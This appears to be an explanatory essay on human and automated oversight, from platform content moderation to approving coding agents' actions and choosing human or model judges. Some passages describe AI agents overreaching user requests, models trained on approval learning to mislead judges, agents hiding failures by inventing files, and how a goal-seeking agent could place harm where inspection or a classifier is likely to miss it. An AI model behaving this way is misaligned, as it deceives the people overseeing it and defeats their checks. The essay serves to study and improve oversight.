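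False alarms are a bigger problem on a real platform than in most tests, because few posts break the rules. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets for Tonneau and colleagues, and about 0.29% were hateful. In a million such tweets, software that catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 2,610 of the 2,900 hateful ones, but also about 19,900 harmless ones. Only 12% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. GPT-5.1, a language model from 2025, also found a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many that were not hateful.

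The best classifiers were much more useful for deciding what people should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. A reviewer reading that group would find one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 if the tweets came in random order.

### What a person can add

Many of the classifiers' mistakes concerned context. They failed to distinguish swearing from attacks on a protected group, and people who expressed hate from people who quoted it. Satire causes similar trouble, since a parody of a bigot may use the bigot's words. Understanding a post can also require knowing that a community uses an old slur affectionately, or that a politician's nickname has become a call to violence. New kinds of abuse are difficult to classify because the training data contain no examples of them.

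Meta replies that its newer systems quickly learn slang and coded words and work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. But a system can cover a language and still misjudge content written in it. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested did particularly poorly in non-European languages.

Human reviewers have an advantage only if they know the language and the place, and platforms have not hired evenly across languages. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many reviewers they have for each official EU language. In its first report, in 2023, X (formerly Twitter) listed 2,294 reviewers for English, 81 for German and 2 for Italian. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that if Twitter's reported staff had first read the tweets most likely to spread hate, they could have prevented a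 meaningful share of users' exposure to hate in English, French and German, but very little in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

Platforms with human reviewers can also miss a great deal. Five months after that day in 2022, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had removed tweets calling for violence no more often than other hateful tweets. It removed scams much more often, so it could enforce a rule when it made the effort. Bluesky also uses software and people. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers judged 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts unsafe. They also judged about one in six of the posts Bluesky had acted on safe, though this may partly reflect different readings of the rules.

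Another argument for human reviewers does not depend on accuracy. Someone who loses an account may lose a business or a way of reaching voters, and many people think that person deserves a hearing from somebody who can understand an unusual explanation. The Digital Services Act partly reflects this view. Platforms must let users challenge a decision, and qualified staff must supervise the answer, so software cannot decide the complaint alone. Meta says people will keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

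### The cuts at TikTok and Meta

TikTok cut its trust and safety staff, who include its reviewers, in both 2025 and 2026. The second round affected Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In Dublin, the company planned a net cut of about 300 jobs, even after creating 320 new ones, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* that the company also announced it would close that office and cut 250 jobs, affecting moderation staff. Some dismissed moderators are fighting the cuts, Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

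Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By the middle of the year, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and the company aimed to raise this to nine in ten for some kinds of content by December, according to the Financial Times, as summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI, but Meta denies this.

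Automation does not account for every lost job, because the platforms are also moving some of the work elsewhere, Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*. According to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, TikTok has mentioned "business partnerships" as well as new technology, and these partnerships may mean more outsourcing.

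Nobody outside the companies has measured how the cuts affected errors. Meta employees told the Guardian that the software often removes harmless posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted from the Guardian in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Meta rejects the criticism and cites its test results.

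Both sides could be right if the employees are describing hard posts and Meta is describing the average. Suppose 95% of posts are easy to judge and 5% are hard. If new software lowers the error rate on easy posts from 5% to 4% but raises it on hard posts from 20% to 25%, it makes about 12% fewer mistakes overall. Meta would have to publish its results by language and type of content to show whether this is happening.

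Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* covers Meta's claim that its weekly mistakes fell by more than 90% between January and the third quarter of 2025. Meta had loosened its rules that January, and a platform that removes fewer posts will wrongly remove fewer even if its judgement does not improve. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so up to 10% of removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram were mistakes. Meta put the total at more than 50 million for the quarter. These figures predate the 2026 announcement, so they cannot show the effect of the latest cuts.

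### Who marks the machine's work?

The software depends on decisions made by the reviewers it replaces. According to heise, Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Measuring the software's errors also requires reviewers' decisions, because "13% fewer mistakes" means little unless someone has decided which answers were right.

If a platform cuts its reviewers, its software can get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose people start using a harmless-looking emoji to threaten a minority. The classifier gives these posts low scores, so they never enter the human queue. Because no reviewer marks them as threats, the next version of the classifier learns to treat the emoji as harmless, and the platform records fewer threats. User reports may reveal the problem, but only if someone who understands the emoji reads them. Platforms also need reviewers when a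 policy changes, because decisions made under the old rules would train the software to give wrong answers.

Appeals are a poor substitute for checking a random sample of decisions. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of the 100 wronged users appeal and the platform restores 15 posts, it has reversed 1.5% of its removals, although 10% were wrong. The reversal rate will be even lower, and so look better, in a language whose speakers find the appeal form confusing or expect nobody to read their appeals. Appeals also don't reveal abusive posts that the software missed, because the people who wrote them have no reason to appeal.

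The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official EU language. This does not help speakers of most African and Asian languages. Platforms have also measured accuracy differently, so their rates are hard to compare.

### Could experts and appeals replace mass review?

A small expert team could do much of the measuring. At the rate Tonneau and colleagues found, a random sample of about 34,500 tweets would contain 100 hateful ones, enough to estimate the share the software misses to within 10 percentage points. If three people judged each tweet for 20 seconds, the work would take 575 hours, or about 72 eight-hour shifts. A large platform could easily repeat this for each major language several times a year. Measuring rarer abuse requires a larger sample. Violent hate made up only 0.025% of tweets, so finding 100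 examples would require a sample of 400,000.

The experts would have to judge each post without seeing the software's verdict, because automation bias could lead them to agree with it and make the software look more accurate than it is. They would also need to review posts with low scores, where unfamiliar kinds of abuse are likely to be. The platform could check the experts by planting posts with known answers.

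But an expert who finds that the software misses 40% of hate in Arabic has not removed any of what it missed. To remove it, a platform needs either better software or enough people to review the posts the software ranks highly. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue in English and about $21 million a year in German. Covering all eight languages they studied would cost 7.9% of revenue, which is a lot for one kind of violation. They simulated this arrangement rather than running it on a platform, but they made cautious assumptions about how much work the reviewers would need to do.

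Sampling and appeals therefore seem sufficient for spam and copies of known material, where software is reliable and people add little. They may also be enough for much graphic violence, since nobody has to watch the posts that software handles. They are a weak replacement for reviewers of hate speech and political speech, particularly in languages where the software performs badly. Even an expert team will have to look at some of the worst material to check the software's decisions about it.

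### Better conditions for reviewers

Investing in the operator means giving reviewers more time, relevant knowledge and protection from harm. A reviewer who decides on a post every 20 seconds gets through more than 1,400 in eight hours, with little chance to look up an unfamiliar phrase. If software handles half of the cases and the platform keeps its reviewers, they can spend twice as long on each remaining case. Platforms that use the software to cut staff give up that extra time. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend several independent judgements for each post, clearer guidelines and targeted training.

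Reviewers can specialise in a language, a country or a type of violation. This should improve their judgement, but a specialist in child abuse material would see it every day, and Spence and DeMarco associated daily exposure with the most distress. If exposure causes the distress, a platform could reduce it by rotating these specialists through other work so that they see the worst material weekly instead of daily, though it would then have to train more of them.

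Pay and job security affect who stays long enough to become good at the work. The University of Queensland (2025) describes research that found harsh employment conditions affect the results of moderators' work. The researchers want platforms to disclose what they spend on moderators, both in-house and outsourced. Contractors often lack good health insurance. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that one moderator had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist.

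Counselling has uncertain benefits. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, reviewers who used their employer's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but were not clearly less distressed overall. Those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, so an independent service might help more than one that reviewers suspect of reporting to their manager.

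Meta also lets reviewers blur images or remove the colour, but in a recent Australian study described by RMIT, neither measure reduced anxiety or later unwanted memories among volunteers who judged disturbing images in a simulated moderation task, perhaps because they imagined the details they could not see. A blur that reviewers can lift from part of an image may work better, because they can check the detail they need without looking at everything else. With a fixed blur, reviewers become less accurate as the blur gets stronger.

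## What AI oversight assumes about its human overseers

Many plans for safe AI rely on a competent person to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to make effective human oversight possible.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. This resembles double reading in breast screening, except that both people start from the machine's answer, so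 automation bias could affect both. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives these dates and explains that late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

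Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which people must catch failures. A supplier must enable people to notice failures, but the article does not specify what evidence would show that they do.

### Green's objection and the reply

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies then legitimise bad systems. A government agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is supposed to correct its errors, and can blame that person for the errors that remain. Green's objection therefore covers the decision to use the system as well as the blame after an accident, which is the focus of Elish's "moral crumple zone".

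Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's remark that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails when institutions design it badly, and that institutions can design it better. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for doing so. The team includes Linda Onnasch, who led the meta-analysis on the lumberjack effect, so they know how often supervisors fail. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so they give no credit for a person's presence alone.

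The framework describes three ways oversight can reduce harm. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to notice a bad output and decide whether to overrule it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either alone, which requires the person to also leave good outputs unchanged.

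Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among several groups of people. A radiologist might correct one report as it arrives, while a developer watches for declining performance over thousands of reports and a compliance officer uses patients' complaints to demand retraining. Only the radiologist has to catch the individual mistake in time. According to Sterz and colleagues, as Faas and colleagues explain, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over their own behaviour (which exhaustion can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly.

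Both sides want evidence that oversight works, but they differ about what should happen without it. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, whereas Gaube and colleagues list the case where effective oversight is impossible as an open question. Green's objection seems right wherever a regulator would reject the system if it had to work alone. If the system is safe enough alone, a weak overseer can still help, as long as the failures they catch would have done more harm than their false overrides do.

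### How overseeing an agent differs from older tasks

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages. Overseeing an agent differs in several ways from reading a mammogram or watching an autopilot, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes many of them.

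Agents produce far more material than a person can read. To follow the work, an overseer has to track the agent's plan, its reasoning, the tools it uses and what each tool returns, while the agent keeps working. When several agents work together, a mistake can also arise because one agent did not pass on something another needed. In practice, the overseer may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan.

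The output is also open-ended. A report or a computer program can be acceptable in many ways and wrong in many more, whereas a mammogram either shows cancer or doesn't. Some harm may never appear in the finished work, as when an agent reads a password file while writing good code.

The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished and usually has other work to do. A busy person may drop monitoring first, as in the complacency experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. But the user knows what the task was for. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that people can contribute context, preferences and expertise that an agent lacks, if they can locate the error.

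Finally, the agent may be better at the task than the person checking it. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control rooms, and it now affects anyone who asks an agent to write code they could not write themselves.

Many organisations have closely supervised their agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. It also describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second system was better at identifying the cases that needed review.

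### How often people approve

Coding agents provide the most data on oversight because they ask for permission so often. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

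A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will accept 97. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do turn down some requests, perhaps when they are deciding what they want rather than checking a line of code.

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research company give coding work to 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run regardless of what the tester decided. They gave the same commands to a classifier that decides whether an action is safe enough to go ahead.

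| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%), so combining the two would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

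Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the study. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so real users may do better. They probably still don't do well, because many have stopped looking at the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code began in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, users could not tell from the request what the command would do to their files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that script.

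Neither being careful in general nor knowing about past problems seems to make people check agents' actions much more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70% compared with 43%), and this remained true after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits, and the volunteers may not be typical.

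The wording of an approval request may matter more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. All the approval requests described the action in plain language. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

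Another group saw only ten requests, because a model had already approved eight of the harmless actions. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, so showing people fewer requests did not make them more careful. But a session of about eleven minutes may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

The last group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could have forbidden these actions, but in 81% of the rules they told the assistant to ask first. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about, and overall they blocked only 39.6% of the seven excessive actions. Yan did not assign people to this group at random, and not every excessive action was harmful. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

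People can also miss defects when they inspect finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed a defect that made a check fail, but when a defect was silent, they often missed it and were confident that the code was fine. Many had run generic checks that could not have revealed the defect.

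### Letting a classifier approve

Developers have begun to replace the person who approves each action. In March 2026 Anthropic released a trial version of "auto mode", in which a classifier makes these decisions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

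In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review these edits later. Riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first blocked. The classifier sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to decide.

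In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the history of a shared project.

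The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Like the driver of a Level 3 car, they have to take over at the hardest moment, and they may not have followed what the agent was doing for hours beforehand. But the testers' catch rate suggests that approving every command had not kept people alert either, so they may have lost little useful practice by switching to auto mode.

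### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent erodes the skills needed to oversee it. People who delegate a task have fewer chances to look for evidence, question results or learn about the work. As a result, they get worse at judging the agent's output, and they delegate more as their checking weakens. Beginners may never learn enough about the work to oversee an agent.

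They also describe a feedback loop. Companies train many AI systems on people's approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training may produce systems that sound more confident, even if developers don't intend it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly warn tool makers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference.

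In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, then asked people with limited time to judge the models' answers. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and by 18 points on programming tasks.

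The evidence that agents erode their overseers' skills is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into older automation, chatbots and AI-assisted writing, along with interviews in which developers describe feeling distant from the code they review. Researchers studying agents themselves have found that people's catch rate falls during a session, that people can be confident and still miss silent defects, and that supervision is tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

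None of these studies tested the same people's unaided skill before and after months of overseeing agents. In one single-session trial, programmers learned less about a new tool when they used an AI assistant. Lasting loss of skill is therefore a prediction from other fields, and the colonoscopy studies show that such predictions do not always come true.

Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose resemble those in aviation and medicine, such as deciding before seeing the machine's answer, planted errors, rotation and regular work without AI. Others are specific to agents. An agent could present all the changes from a logical unit of work together, so that the overseer can judge them as a whole. Organisations could compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log. They could also track how long people spend on each review, since approval that gets faster while the work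 gets more complex suggests that people have stopped reading. This is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers might misuse the data.

They also want the overseer to be someone other than the person who benefits when the agent's work is approved. This would remove the conflict between using an agent and checking it, but it requires a second person, and few individual users have one.

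One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that tired people won't read the logs even if they are better, and that explanations can mislead.

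The last objection is that well-aligned systems will not need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human approval cannot produce them if the people approving have stopped looking closely. This is convincing about the present, but it is a weaker answer to developers who agree that people make poor overseers and conclude that a classifier should do the job. Mitchell and colleagues would use automated checks to supplement human review, but Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to what its classifier caught. A human reviewer would have to contribute something else, such as a judgement about whether the work was worth doing.

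### Better human judges or model judges

The choice between improving people and replacing them also comes up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers need judges to decide which answers to reward in training and whether a system is safe. As the systems improve, their answers become harder for people to judge.

One approach is to help the human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. For each question, two language models that had read the story argued for opposing answers and could quote from it. People who followed a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help.

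AI critiques can help too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many as the model alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

These experiments leave open how well such help would work on harder questions. Khan's debaters could point to passages in a story that answered the question, but many questions about AI safety have no such text. Debate also rewards persuasion, which may favour the truth in some subjects more than in others. Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, training human judges, for example to recognise fluent nonsense, but they present no trial showing that this improves oversight of agents.

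The alternative is to let models judge, which costs less and avoids human fatigue. Salman Rahman and colleagues compared human and AI judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People judged contested factual claims better after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI. But AI judges given human-like beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people.

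Models have done worse than people at judging proposals for safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than chance.

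Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. Random guessing would match between about 40% and 60% of the labels in most runs, so small differences between the models mean little. Models had improved greatly at mathematics and coding since the earlier test, but the newer ones showed no sign of catching up with people on this one.

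Together with Anthropic's experiment, this suggests that the right judge depends on the kind of decision. A classifier is much better than a tired person at noticing that a command would delete a database, because people can describe that kind of danger in advance and the classifier applies the description every time. But choosing a promising line of research requires a judgement that nobody has managed to write down. Even the 77% figure measures only agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

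Model judges can also share the weaknesses of the systems they judge. Anthropic's classifier is a Claude model, and if it misunderstands an instruction in the same way as the model it checks, it provides little protection. Mitchell and colleagues think the shift from human to AI feedback in training makes it harder for people to correct a system that is going wrong.

### What carries over from cockpits and clinics

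Several lessons from older fields apply almost unchanged to overseeing AI agents. People miss rare failures, check less when they are busy, and do worst on some of the cases that the machine also gets wrong. Organizations can plant errors to measure what share people catch, as airports do and Anthropic did in its experiment.

Agents even have an advantage over aircraft, because most software work can be paused. A pilot has to deal with a failure while the plane keeps moving, but a developer can make an agent work on a copy of the data and stop before any step that can't be undone. A person who can reverse a mistake the next morning doesn't need to react as quickly as a test driver. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of their answers were limits, visibility or a way to reverse what the agent had done.

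The older picture of human oversight accounts less well for deliberate failures. An agent that pursued a goal of its own and could predict what its overseer would inspect might hide a failure where the overseer was most likely to miss it, whereas the tumours a radiologist looks for are not hidden on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. The closest parallel is airport security, where a smuggler can choose a cluttered bag to make an item harder to spot.

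The rate at which people catch accidental errors may not predict how often they catch deliberate ones. Suppose people inspect one action in ten. An accidental error then has a 10% chance of being inspected. A deliberate one has the same chance if the agent cannot tell which actions people will inspect, and no chance if it can. Random checks are therefore much more useful than predictable ones. If an agent needs 20 harmful actions to reach its goal, people who inspect one action in ten at random have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of inspecting at least one of them.

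But inspectors still have to recognise harmful actions. If they catch only 13.6% of the harmful actions they inspect, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 24%. Having a classifier do the inspections would raise that chance again, unless the agent had learned what the classifier misses.

In driving, flying and radiology, the right answer usually becomes known eventually. Tests can show whether some code works, but a research plan, a legal strategy or policy advice can't be checked that way, at least not for years. Where there is no agreed answer, as in much of content review, nobody can calculate what share of the machine's errors people catch, or tell a person who corrected the machine from one who wrongly overruled it.

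Pilots and radiologists learned to do their tasks before they began to supervise machines that do them, but many people who oversee AI agents never learned the tasks they oversee. For example, someone who cannot program can have an agent build a website. Refresher training would not help them check it, because they have no earlier skill to refresh. An organisation can still hire programmers to check such work. But if agents take on tasks that no person can do, there will be nobody to hire, and practice without the machine will not give anyone the skill.

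Researchers can study on a small scale how people supervise a system that knows more than they do. They choose judges who know less than the machine and check their verdicts against answers that only the researchers have. Khan and colleagues did this by withholding the story from their judges. Such experiments measure how much help the judges need, but only on questions somebody can already answer.
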